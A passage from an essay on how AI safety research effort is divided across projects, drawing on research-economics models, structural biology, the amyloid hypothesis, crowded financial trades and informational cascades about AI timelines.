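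For the second step, an evaluator can give each project 10 points in the scenario where it would be most useful and fewer in the others. The points compare a project only with itself, so they don't show which project is best. A simple measure of dependence is then

short-timelines share = points at 3 years / total points in all three scenarios

A project that would be equally useful in all three scenarios has a share of 33 percent. The points in this example are guesses meant to illustrate the test.

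| Project | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years | Short-timelines share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a current model for dangerous abilities | 10 | 3 | 1 | 71% |
| Developing a mathematical theory of AI agents | 2 | 7 | 10 | 11% |
| Training new researchers | 3 | 10 | 10 | 13% |

**Testing a current model** is most useful if that model, or one much like it, becomes dangerous. It also requires somebody to act on the results and the model to behave the same way in tests as in normal use. In 25 years nobody will need to know what a model from 2026 could do, but the project still gets a point because some of its methods and staff may remain useful. Other kinds of testing would have a lower short-timelines share. For example, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 11 papers on what models understand about themselves and their situation, including whether they can tell they are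 being tested. Findings on that subject could matter for many generations of models.

**Mathematical theory** takes time for researchers to develop and engineers to apply, and the results have to fit whatever kind of AI is built. Ord lists foundational research among the slow activities, which is why mathematical theory gets only 2 points at 3 years. That may be too low. If AI systems can do much of the mathematics themselves, a theory that would have taken people ten years might be ready in two. With 6 points at 3 years, its short-timelines share would rise from 11 to 26 percent. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how fast research will go as well as when transformative AI will arrive.

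The value of **training new researchers** depends on how long the training takes. A short course might produce useful staff within a year, but a student who starts a PhD in 2026 may not finish until the 2030s. On longer timelines, those students can train others. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. The 10 points at 25 years depend on enough trainees staying in the field, which a training program could check by tracking its graduates.

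The third step is to convert each project's points to percentages of its total, take the smaller percentage in each scenario, and add these up. Testing gets 71, 21 and 7 percent of its points from the three scenarios, and theory gets 11, 37 and 53 percent, so their overlap is 11 + 21 + 7, or 39 percent. The overlap between theory and training is 91 percent. Grants to mathematicians and to a summer school would both do badly if AI arrived in three years, even though a funder might think of them as very different.

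The lists of assumptions are still necessary, because two projects can depend on the same AI timeline and fail for different reasons. A theory project might fail because the theory doesn't fit future AI systems, and a training program might fail because the trainees all leave for better-paid jobs. A funder who supports both has some protection against each of those failures, but very little if advanced AI arrives early.

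The same method works for a whole field. If a field divided its money equally among the three projects in the table, its average short-timelines share would be 32 percent, which is almost exactly balanced. If it spent 80 percent on testing and divided the rest equally between the other two, the average would be about 60 percent. So two fields with the same three projects could have very different exposure to a wrong forecast.

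The weakness is that the result depends on who chooses the points. Researchers who want funding have a reason to say that their projects will be useful whenever AI arrives. Evaluators with no stake in the grants would be better, especially if several worked separately and disagreed in public. They would also need to assess projects individually, since "testing" covers both a report on one model and a method that could last for decades.

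### How small the field is

The best reply to the claim that AI safety is overcrowded is that the field is tiny compared with AI development. According to Transformer, training a single leading model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder that year, contributed $351 million, enough to pay for about one such model.

Funding for AI safety was still far smaller than investment in AI in 2026. The funders in the *Bulletin* expect to give about $1.8 billion in total, while Nvidia's AI deals from July are worth $750 billion. The comparison is approximate because the deals may take years to complete and the $1.8 billion excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. But even ten times as much safety funding would be less than 3 percent of the value of the deals.

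Safety makes up a much larger share of academic research than the spending figures suggest. Safety papers were 8.3 percent of those accepted at two of the three main machine learning conferences in 2026, up from 0.3 percent across all three in 2019. However, many of these papers deal with narrow problems that have little to do with an AI takeover.

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main limit on its grants. It was recruiting when it wrote this, but it was also turning down proposals it considered good. A field with 1,100 people and dozens of research lines has probably not run out of useful work, though some popular topics could have more people than they need.

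The field's small size is a good reason not to worry about falling returns, but it doesn't prevent projects from losing value together if most of them depend on the same AI timeline.

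## Does research lose value when many people pursue the same idea?

A published result keeps its value however many people use it, but each extra team that tries to produce the same result usually adds less than the one before. In a crowded trade, every purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Returns to research fall instead because a problem only needs to be solved once. Adding researchers can also help, because some lines of research produce little until enough people work on them.

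### What another attempt adds

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with the observation that people can use the same knowledge repeatedly without "wear and tear". If one team found a reliable way to tell whether an AI model is lying, every AI company could use it, and it would be no less useful to the hundredth company than if the other 99 didn't have it.

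For the same reason, a second team that independently found the same method would add very little. Sociologists have long known that several people often make the same discovery separately. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that more work is duplicated than these cases show, since historians of science rarely mention the teams that tried and failed.

Research loses value this way only when people are attempting the same goal. Ten teams that attack an AI model may find ten different weaknesses, each worth fixing.

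### Ten teams on one line or two

Suppose ten teams are trying to solve one problem. Their research line depends on a shared assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 20 percent chance of success, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. With all ten teams on this line:

1. If the assumption holds, each team fails with probability 0.8, so all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 percent.
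2. At least one team therefore succeeds with probability 89.3 percent.
3. The assumption holds only half the time, so the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 89.3, or 44.6 percent.

Now suppose five of the teams move to a second line, which depends on an unrelated assumption that also has a 50 percent chance of being true:

1. If a line's assumption holds, all five of its teams fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8 percent, so at least one succeeds with probability 67.2 percent.
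2. Allowing for the chance that the assumption is false, each line succeeds with probability 33.6 percent.
3. Both lines fail with probability 0.664 × 0.664, or 44.1 percent, so the chance that somebody solves the problem is 55.9 percent.

Each team still has a 10 percent chance of success, so together they still produce one success on average. But when they all pursue the same line of research, their successes tend to occur together. Half the time there are none, and the other half there are almost always one or more, with an average of two. The second success is wasted if the first has already solved the problem.

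A funder who doesn't mind risk can still prefer to divide teams between two lines of research. If a solution is worth $100 million, dividing them raises the expected value from $44.6 million to $55.9 million. Shares are different because every share that does well pays its owner. If each successful team earned a separate $10 million, the expected total would be $10 million with either arrangement, and only someone who disliked risk would have a reason to divide the teams.

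Moving a team to a second line of research can help even if that line is less promising than the first. The tenth team on the first line raises the chance of success by only 1.3 percentage points, while on an empty second line it would add 5.7 points. The move would still help if the second line's assumption had only a 12 percent chance of being true.

The gain from dividing the teams depends on the two lines relying on different assumptions. If both rely on the same assumption, the chance of success stays at 44.6 percent, however different the projects look. If exactly one of the two assumptions must be true, the chance rises to 67.2 percent.

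### How sensible researchers can divide their work badly

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem", because only model building could have solved it. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better if a few had chosen the method that seemed worse.

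Kitcher gives a formula for the best division. If method 1 can work with probability p₁ and method 2 with a lower probability p₂, and they can't both work, then the number of people on method 1 should be

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

where N is the total number of researchers, ln is the natural logarithm, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. The community should start from an even split and move some people to the better method. It should move fewer if a small group is enough to give a method a fair try.

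Suppose ten researchers are split between two methods, one with a 60 percent chance of being able to work and the other with a 30 percent chance. If a method can work, each person using it has a 20 percent chance of success, which makes k about 0.22. The formula gives 6.6 people on the better method, and the best whole number is seven.

| How the researchers choose | People on each method | Chance that someone succeeds |
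|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 10 and 0 | 53.6% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize for the discovery | 9 and 1 | 57.9% |
| Someone assigns them to maximize the chance of success | 7 and 3 | 62.1% |

The middle row uses Kitcher's suggestion that ambition can help divide researchers between methods. If everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, one person can improve their chance by switching to the second method, which nobody else uses, instead of competing with nine rivals on the first. In this example, ambition leads only one person to switch, but the community needs three people to switch. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers come closer to the best division when a few people are enough to give a method nearly its full chance of success.

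Some models of how scientists divide their work assume that every researcher knows how promising each method is. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized such models and prefer one in which scientists learn which approaches are promising by exploring them, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Their model is probably closer to AI safety research, since nobody knows the chance that a given line of research will prevent an AI takeover.

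### Competing for credit

People can share knowledge without using it up, but they compete for credit for discovering it. Dasgupta and Maskin modeled two teams that compete for the whole reward. Unusual projects cost more, but the more similar the teams' projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better result. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, under certain conditions, the teams choose projects that are too similar, even though neither team dislikes risk.

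In a simple example, teams A and B can both use a familiar method that has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, it works for both and they share the credit. Team B could instead try an unusual method, which has a 30 percent chance of working whether or not the familiar one does.

| | Both use the familiar method | B tries the unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone succeeds | 50% | 65% |
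| A's expected credit, as a share of the full amount | 25% | 42.5% |
| B's expected credit | 25% | 22.5% |

If B switched, a discovery would become more likely, but A would get all the benefit. B has no selfish reason to switch unless the unusual method has at least a one-in-three chance of working, even though society would gain from any chance above zero.

In practice, a team that comes second keeps much of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to a discovery in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, received 21 percent fewer citations. At that rate, two teams that both succeed would each get, on average, about 90 percent of full credit instead of half. B would then stay with the familiar method unless the unusual one had at least a 47 percent chance of success. A large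 penalty for coming second encourages researchers to avoid popular problems, so reducing it could make crowding worse.

Other models give different results. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986) found that neither firms nor society prefer correlated projects as such. In Letina's *The road not taken* (2016), stronger competition between firms increases the variety of projects. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that if unusual projects cost no more and were just as likely to succeed, rivals would choose different ones without encouragement. They call their conclusion tentative, though they also write that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

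### Too many people on the best problems

Researchers also have to choose between problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, argue that competition leads too many researchers to work on "hot" problems, those with a high expected return for each researcher. A problem can be hot because it is easy, even if solving it isn't worth much.

Suppose one problem is worth 2 and another is worth 1. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 37.5 percent, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 50 percent, as in one of Hopenhayn and Squintani's examples. If both work on the more valuable problem, the total expected value is 1, or 0.5 for each researcher. If one moves to the other problem, the total rises to 1.125, but the researcher who moves expects only 0.375, so both stay.

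The second researcher on the valuable problem adds 0.25 to the total but expects to receive 0.5. The other 0.25 comes from the first researcher, whose expected reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This is the closest research comes to the erosion of returns in a market. The second researcher takes credit from the first, as a new investor takes profit from existing ones, but the knowledge is still free for everyone.

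In the full model, people keep joining hot problems until the average reward is the same for every problem. To get the most value from a fixed number of researchers, the last person to join each problem should add the same amount of value. These two divisions differ because part of a newcomer's reward would otherwise have gone to others. In one calculation, where people can't change problems later, the best division produces up to about 20 percent more value than competition does.

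Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses can be much larger when people move between problems. Solving the best problem today leaves worse problems for later, so there is less reason to hurry than competitors believe. Each time somebody solves a crowded problem, everyone else working on it has to start again on another.

The bias disappears in the special case where extra researchers don't get in one another's way and can switch problems without any loss. It is then best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem and move together to the next. AI safety researchers are unlikely to meet either condition fully. For example, someone who has spent years studying the insides of neural networks can't become an expert on international law in a week.

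### Evidence from structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, to test whether competition affects real research. The archive records when scientists collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure. It also includes objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the data are and how well the structure fits them.

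Hill and Stein selected 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated how attractive each project would have looked beforehand by predicting how often other papers would cite the result, based on facts such as the protein's source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, so they are a rough measure of a project's appeal.

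They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this scale with proteins at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race, in which a second team had submitted its own structure before the winner's became public. Scientists finished these proteins' structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

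The result changed very little after adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, which might make the promising ones harder to work on. Structural genomics groups provide a better check. The US government funds them to work out a wide variety of structures, and they care less about publishing first. The drop in quality for more promising proteins was smaller in these groups than elsewhere, which is what we would expect if competition causes much of the drop.

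Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine that another team was probably doing the same project, and others to imagine that nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group's score for planned checks was also 3.4 percent lower. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, mostly responded in the same direction. However, answers about an imaginary project are weaker evidence than what researchers did in a real one.

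Other scientists later recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually required a new experiment, so Hill and Stein put the cost of the improvements at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The second team's work was useful in these cases, but the first team could have reached the same quality for less money by taking longer.

This evidence concerns races to finish a particular result, so it doesn't show that scientists choose the wrong topics. It is still relevant to AI safety, where researchers who expect transformative AI soon already have a reason to hurry, and a rival about to publish the same experiment gives them another.

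### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research put much of its effort into one idea, the *amyloid cascade hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, proposed in the early 1990s, deposits of a protein called amyloid beta start the disease, and tangles of another protein, tau, follow. In the 2021–22 fiscal year, the US National Institutes of Health spent about $1.6 billion, around half of its Alzheimer's funding, on projects that mention amyloid, according to Undark's *Why Alzheimer’s Scientists Are Re-thinking the Amyloid Hypothesis* (2025). This figure probably overstates the concentration, since a project can mention amyloid while studying something else.

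Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, classified 497 mid-stage and late-stage drug trials that finished between 2010 and May 2026. Thirty-one percent of them targeted amyloid, including 11 of the 12 largest. Nearly all the amyloid trials failed to show a benefit for patients. The drugs worked in different ways, but all were based on the assumption that removing amyloid, or stopping the body from making it, would help.

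Some researchers say the focus on amyloid kept better ideas out. The neuroscientist Daniel Alkon said the field would otherwise be 10 or 15 years further ahead, according to SP Foundation's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer’s cabal thwarted progress* (2019). Another scientist recalled an official telling her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" if she wanted more grants. Their accounts are good evidence of pressure to conform, but nobody can check Alkon's estimate, and he had started a company to develop his own treatment.

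Dennis Selkoe, a Harvard professor and prominent supporter of the hypothesis, told The Free Press that nobody had organized to hold back other work. He called the outcome "a competition of ideas" and said funders and journals had rejected some of his own work too. In the models above, though, a field can become too concentrated without anyone organizing it, so both he and the critics could be partly right.

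Defenders can also point to progress. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer’s* (2022) reports that patients taking the anti-amyloid drug lecanemab had 27 percent less cognitive decline in a large trial that year. David Schneider-Joseph, an engineer from outside the field, concludes in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* after six months of reading that the hypothesis is "basically completely solid".

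Experts still disagree about whether these drugs help patients enough to matter. A 2026 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants and called the drugs' effects on thinking and dementia "trivial" (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Cochrane Review*). Critics mostly objected to the review's methods (康, 2026, *抗阿茲海默症藥物療效定義引論戰 醫療界籲以病患為中心*). In the same article, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argues that the field has never agreed on how large a benefit has to be to matter to patients.

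A stronger defense of the concentration is that other approaches did no better. Guth, who is very critical of the field, counts more than 300 trials of drugs aimed at neither amyloid nor tau and says that almost all of them failed too. Spreading the money more evenly might therefore not have produced a treatment. In the ten-team example, moving a team helped only if the second line had at least a 12 percent chance.

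But many of the alternatives had far fewer chances to succeed. Guth found 153 trials of drugs aimed at amyloid, but only 23 of drugs aimed at tau and 22 of drugs aimed at inflammation in the brain. The record may also be changing. In November 2026, a mid-stage trial called CELIA found that an experimental drug slowed the decline of some mental abilities by more than half (Bone, 2026, *Investigational Alzheimer's drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests*).

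The Alzheimer's case therefore shows how projects with a shared assumption can fail together, but it doesn't show how much the field lost by concentrating on that assumption. To estimate that loss, researchers would need to know how the neglected ideas would have done with more money and people.

### When more people help

Repeating someone else's work is often worthwhile. Suppose one in ten surprising findings is true, and an experiment detects 80 percent of true findings but wrongly supports 5 percent of false ones. After one positive experiment, the finding has a 64 percent chance of being true. After a second, independent one, the chance is 97 percent, and after a third it is 99.8 percent, so a fourth would add almost nothing. But if every team uses the same flawed method, they may all repeat the same mistake.

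Researchers who work on similar things can also share tools. The structural genomics groups work out the structures of a wide range of proteins partly to make later structures easier to solve. In AI safety, good software for studying the insides of models might take years to build, which would be well worth it for 200 users but not for two.

Some lines also need a *critical mass*, or enough people to make real progress. Kitcher's second model covers this case. If a line needs m teams to reach its full potential, the share of that potential that n teams reach is

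3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³

up to the point where n equals m. The first few teams add little, later ones add more, and the last few add little again. With m at 10, a single team reaches less than 3 percent of the line's potential, while five reach half of it.

This can reverse the result of the ten-team example. Each line of research again depends on an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, but now a line with enough teams always succeeds if its assumption is true.

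| Teams needed for full potential | Ten teams on one line | Five on each of two lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 44% |
| 20 | 25% | 15% |

Splitting ten teams between two lines of research is much better than putting them all on one if five teams are enough for each line, but if a line needs ten or more, splitting them leaves both lines too weak.

A field can also get stuck on one line of research because other lines need a critical mass of researchers. If a neglected line needs five teams, the first team to switch will accomplish very little alone, so everyone may stay where they are even when a joint move would help. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may solve this. A funder could do the same by supporting several teams together.

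Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, has argued that safety work may have this kind of return. A research line might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only once it is mature, and maturing it may be very hard. In that case, it could be right for everyone to work on the line that best fits the kind of AI that companies are likely to build. Nanda expects returns to rise with the first few people and fall later, but he doesn't think it's obvious when they start to fall in such a small field. He still sees some value in variety because trying different approaches produces information. Whether safety research should spread its risks is a separate dispute.

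His argument is more convincing for some kinds of work than others. A complete method for checking whether an advanced AI system is safe may be useless until all its parts work, but a test that finds one dangerous ability can be useful immediately, even if nobody builds a complete set of tests.

Duplication is likely to be the bigger problem when several capable teams want the same answer, one good answer is enough, and a few teams can test the idea properly. Adding people to a line of research is likely to help when results build on one another, need independent confirmation, or depend on expensive shared tools. The same line of research can be in each situation at different times, so a funder who was right to concentrate people on it in 2024 might be wrong to keep adding them in 2027.

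Most lines of AI safety research look small enough for critical mass to matter. Arb Research's review averaged about ten papers and posts per heading. That average doesn't show how many teams a line needs, and some papers under a popular heading will answer different questions. But a researcher who joins a line with only two or three people could easily do more good than one who starts another line alone.

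## What can take the place of a price signal in research?

Nothing in research does everything a price does for investors, but several things do part of it. Credit for discoveries can reward people who succeed on neglected problems, forecasting platforms reward accurate predictions, and published lists show where people are working. A substitute also has less to match than one might expect, because market prices often don't show how crowded a trade is, and an investor who is right can still be ruined.

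### What a price does for an investor

Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays $100 if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. A price of $50 implies a probability of about 50 percent. If many more people want the contract, the price might rise to $80, and everyone can see that demand has grown. The rise also discourages new buyers, who can now gain only $20 instead of $50. Anyone who thinks the crowd is wrong can sell the contract short at $80, risking $20 to gain $80.

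Researchers choosing a project don't automatically get a price signal. If 200 people take up short-timelines work, the 201st doesn't face a higher price for joining them. Someone who stays away earns no profit if the 200 turn out to be wrong.

### Where market prices fall short

In *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, Stein (2009) questions whether markets become more accurate as professionals replace individual investors. One reason he gives is that traders using what he calls "unanchored" strategies can't know how many others are entering the same trade.

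An anchor is an independent estimate of what the asset is worth. In the earlier example, a fund that knows the share will eventually pay $124 can stay out at $120, because only $4 of profit is left. It doesn't need to know who else has bought. Momentum traders have no such estimate, so at $120 they can't tell whether the price still has room to rise or other momentum traders have already pushed it too high.

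Suppose good news will eventually raise a share from $100 to $120, and each purchase adds $1 to the price. Momentum traders don't know the $120 figure, but they know from experience that there is usually room for about 20 purchases. Each expects five traders to take part, so each buys four shares.

| Traders who take part | Price after they buy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $108 | $12 too low |
| 5 | $120 | None |
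| 10 | $140 | $20 too high |

The traders could all see the price, but they couldn't tell from it when to stop. Trying to be different may not help much either. *Trading in Crowded Markets* notes that asset managers work hard to distinguish their strategies but often still build their portfolios on correlated signals.

Stein also worries about borrowing. Traders who choose the level of debt that suits them best ignore the harm their forced sales would do to others, which makes a severe crash more likely. He suggests that capital requirements for traders could sometimes help.

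Traders can also spend money to find out what others are doing. *Leaning in crowded markets* (2020) models this and finds that adding traders neither worsens crowding nor directs capital any better. But it makes people worse off overall, because more traders pay to learn one another's positions and society gains nothing from it.

Traders who know what an asset is worth may still be unable to profit from that knowledge. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits a total of 6,500 marks with the exchanges. The prices must meet by the delivery date, so the trade will earn 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. A trader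 who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though a newcomer with enough cash could now make a certain 10,000 marks from the same trade.

Most of these traders manage other people's money, which makes the problem worse. In an example from Shleifer and Vishny's model, scaled up to dollars, an asset will certainly be worth $100. Pessimistic sellers have pushed its price down to $90, and the funds that know its true value have put all of their $20 million into it. The sellers then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to about $76. The funds lose $3 million and their investors withdraw another $600,000, so the funds have to sell some of the asset even though the return from holding it has risen from 11 percent to 31 percent.

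Investors have reason to withdraw their money after a loss, because they don't understand the trade and the manager could be either unlucky or bad at the job. Managers who fear withdrawals may also sell before anyone asks for money back. Shleifer and Vishny expect this to hurt new funds most, because investors have less reason to trust them.

Some funds prevent investors from withdrawing money for a fixed period. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* finds that this only partly solves the problem, and estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up about 1.5 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. So markets pay people who correctly bet against the crowd, but mainly those who can afford to wait.

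### How a group can copy its way into a mistake

An *informational cascade* occurs when people ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them, because copying is sensible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can start from little evidence.

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to do something. They can see what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose the choice is whether to move to short-timelines work, which is worthwhile only if short timelines are correct. At the start the chances look even, and each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 75 percent of the time. A cascade could develop like this:

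1. The first researcher's evidence favors short timelines, so they move.
2. The second can infer what the first one's evidence was. If their own evidence agrees, they move too. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and they toss a coin, which in this case also leads them to move.
3. The third sees that two people have moved. Even if the third's own evidence points the other way, short timelines still have a 58 percent chance of being correct, so the third moves as well.
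4. The fourth knows that the third would have moved regardless, so the third's choice tells them nothing. They face the same decision and make the same choice, as does everyone after them.

A thousand researchers could end up on short-timelines work because of the evidence of two people, one of whom may have chosen by tossing a coin. Overall, this process leads the group to the right choice about 81 percent of the time, hardly better than the 75 percent one person would manage alone. If just eleven people had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right 97 percent of the time.

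Joining costs the same for everyone in this model, but with a market price, the cost would change with each trade. Suppose the $100 contract starts at $50 and traders have equally strong evidence. The first purchase raises the price to $75 and the second raises it to $90. A third trader whose evidence points the other way thinks the contract is worth $75, and so has reason to sell at $90 instead of copying the first two. The sale reveals the third trader's evidence, and the price falls.

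Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that price changes prevent herding when traders are unsure only about how an event affects an asset's value. If traders are also unsure whether anything has happened, they may herd, but this need not distort the price because the market gives less weight to trades made during herding. If they also don't know how good one another's information is, herding can temporarily push prices away from the asset's value. This last case seems closest to AI timelines, where people disagree about whose judgment to trust.

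Cascades are also fragile. A single piece of public evidence, even if it is weaker than what one person privately knows, can make people start using their own evidence again. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, publishing an average of ten extra pieces of evidence over a thousand decisions raised the chance of reaching the right choice from 81 to 98 percent.

### Copying other people's AI timelines

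Agreement about timelines can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how people came to agree. Suppose short timelines start with an even chance of being correct, and then ten colleagues say they believe in them.

| How the ten colleagues reached their view | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|
| Each had separate evidence that is right 75% of the time | Over 99.99% |
| Each studied the same report, which is right 90% of the time | About 90% |
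| Nine copied the tenth, whose evidence is right 75% of the time | 75% |

Ten people who study a report separately are unlikely to all misread it, but people who copy one reader's conclusion also copy any misreading behind it. Neither group can correct an error in the report itself.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that many people in the field were copying without realizing it, and that they treated one another's timelines as separate opinions when all of them might come from about ten people. In a survey he ran that October, 91 forum users said whom they relied on for timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report, and each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. The respondents chose to take part, and people may like to say that they think for themselves,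 so the survey can't show how common copying was.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, argues that most efforts to reduce extreme risks from AI assume AGI will arrive in less than a decade, and that fewer people have independently reached this view than it seems. He cites his own career as an example of copying others. In 2016 he gave elaborate reasons for working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He now wishes he had said he was working on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, was.

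In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski says his median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo. He had recently leaned towards the shorter estimate, partly because AI companies had shown that they could change their methods when progress slowed.

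Clarke points out in a reply to a reader that accepting an argument after examining it is different from copying a conclusion. But another reader warned that people may believe they are weighing technical reasons when they are trusting the person who gave those reasons, and that someone has usually selected the arguments they hear.

These accounts are good evidence that copying happens, but they don't show how much of the field's agreement depends on it. A copied belief can also be correct. Todd found that AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so people who copied forecasts of shorter timelines have done better so far than those who copied longer ones. They may still be too confident, and if the forecasts are wrong, everyone who copied them will be wrong at the same time.

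Benson-Tilsen's follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, recommends naming the people you rely on and giving your own probability before you adjust it for other people's views. A reader who replied to Forethought's article on broad timelines did something similar. They gave full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five, then said separately that deferring to other experts didn't change their timelines much. If everyone did this, people would see one another's evidence as well as their choices, and could correct a mistaken consensus as contrary evidence built up.

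Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied the main strategic questions themselves. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question could take a whole career. For timelines, a reasonable compromise is to expect more independent thought from people whose projects depend heavily on the date. Someone writing an emergency plan for 2028 should know why they believe the forecast behind it, while it's fine for someone who trains new researchers to copy a forecast.

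### Credit for being first

The possible substitutes for a price do different jobs, and only some of them reward people for being right when most others are wrong.

| Substitute | What it mainly shows | Does it reward correct dissent? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for being first | Truth, if others can check the result | Yes, if a neglected line succeeds |
| Slower communication | Nothing directly | No |
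| Grant decisions | Popularity among funders | Only if a funder decides to |
| Forecasting platforms | Truth about dates | Yes, though often only with points |
| Lists of who works on what | Crowding | No |

Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that this custom helps divide researchers sensibly between lines of research when making the same discovery twice adds little. Kitcher had made a similar point about ambition, but Strevens also used it to explain why the first discoverer gets so much more credit than people who were close behind.

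Credit can work somewhat like a price because each researcher's expected share falls as others join the same line of work. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two methods, this led one researcher to choose the less promising method.

To respond in this way, researchers need to know how many others are working on each line of research. But researchers often keep unfinished work private, so, like Stein's traders, they may not know. The penalty for coming second is also smaller in practice than in Strevens's argument, as Hill and Stein's study of structural biology found.

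Credit also doesn't reward people for avoiding a mistake. A trader who sees that a share is overpriced can short it, but a researcher who correctly sees that a popular line of research will fail gets no credit for staying away, unless they prove it in a paper that others care about. And credit depends on someone being able to check the result. If no AI takeover happens, it may never be clear which projects helped to prevent it, and the credit may go to the ones people admired most.

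### Slower communication

A field can also keep unpopular ideas alive by sharing results less widely. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who choose between two treatments. Each uses whichever looks better based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky ones can persuade them all to give up the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

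Suppose an old treatment works for 50 percent of patients and a new one works for 60 percent. Two groups each test the new treatment on ten patients and will drop it if it helps fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is a 13 percent chance that both will drop it. If each looks only at its own results, the chance is about 3 percent, so at least one group is more likely to continue and discover that the new treatment is better. But the groups may also disagree for much longer.

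Zollman found that stubborn scientists can preserve variety in the same way. But if they also share few results, they may never agree, even when the evidence is good. He concluded that a field needs to keep variety for a while and then give it up.

Later work cast doubt on how often slower communication helps. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the numbers in Zollman's kind of model and found that it helped mainly when the problem was hard, because there were few scientists, the experiments were small or the treatments were almost equally good. Likewise, if the example above had 100 patients in each group, the chance that both drop the better treatment would be far below 1 percent whether or not they shared results.

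Secrecy is a poor policy for most AI safety experiments because researchers can often repeat them many times on a current model. Forecasts of transformative AI are closer to Zollman's hard case, since there is little direct evidence and nobody can rerun history. Forecasters can get most of the benefit of secrecy by writing down their estimates before discussing them, while still sharing all their results.

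### Grant decisions

A price combines the judgments of many people who lose money if they are wrong. A grant also attaches a sum of money to an idea, but it may depend on the opinion of one or two people who have no money at stake.

Funders can also start cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns of the rejections can reasonably lean towards rejecting it too, even though the second referee may have relied on the first one's decision. The same could happen to a proposal that two funders have turned down.

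A large, well-informed funder makes it more likely that others will copy its choices instead of using their own evidence. Suppose that in the cascade model the first person to decide is right 76 percent of the time and everyone else is right 75 percent of the time. The second person will always copy the first, so everyone's choice depends on one person's evidence. If the first person were right only 74 percent of the time, the second would use their own evidence, and later people could learn from both. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it can be better for the best-informed people to decide last.

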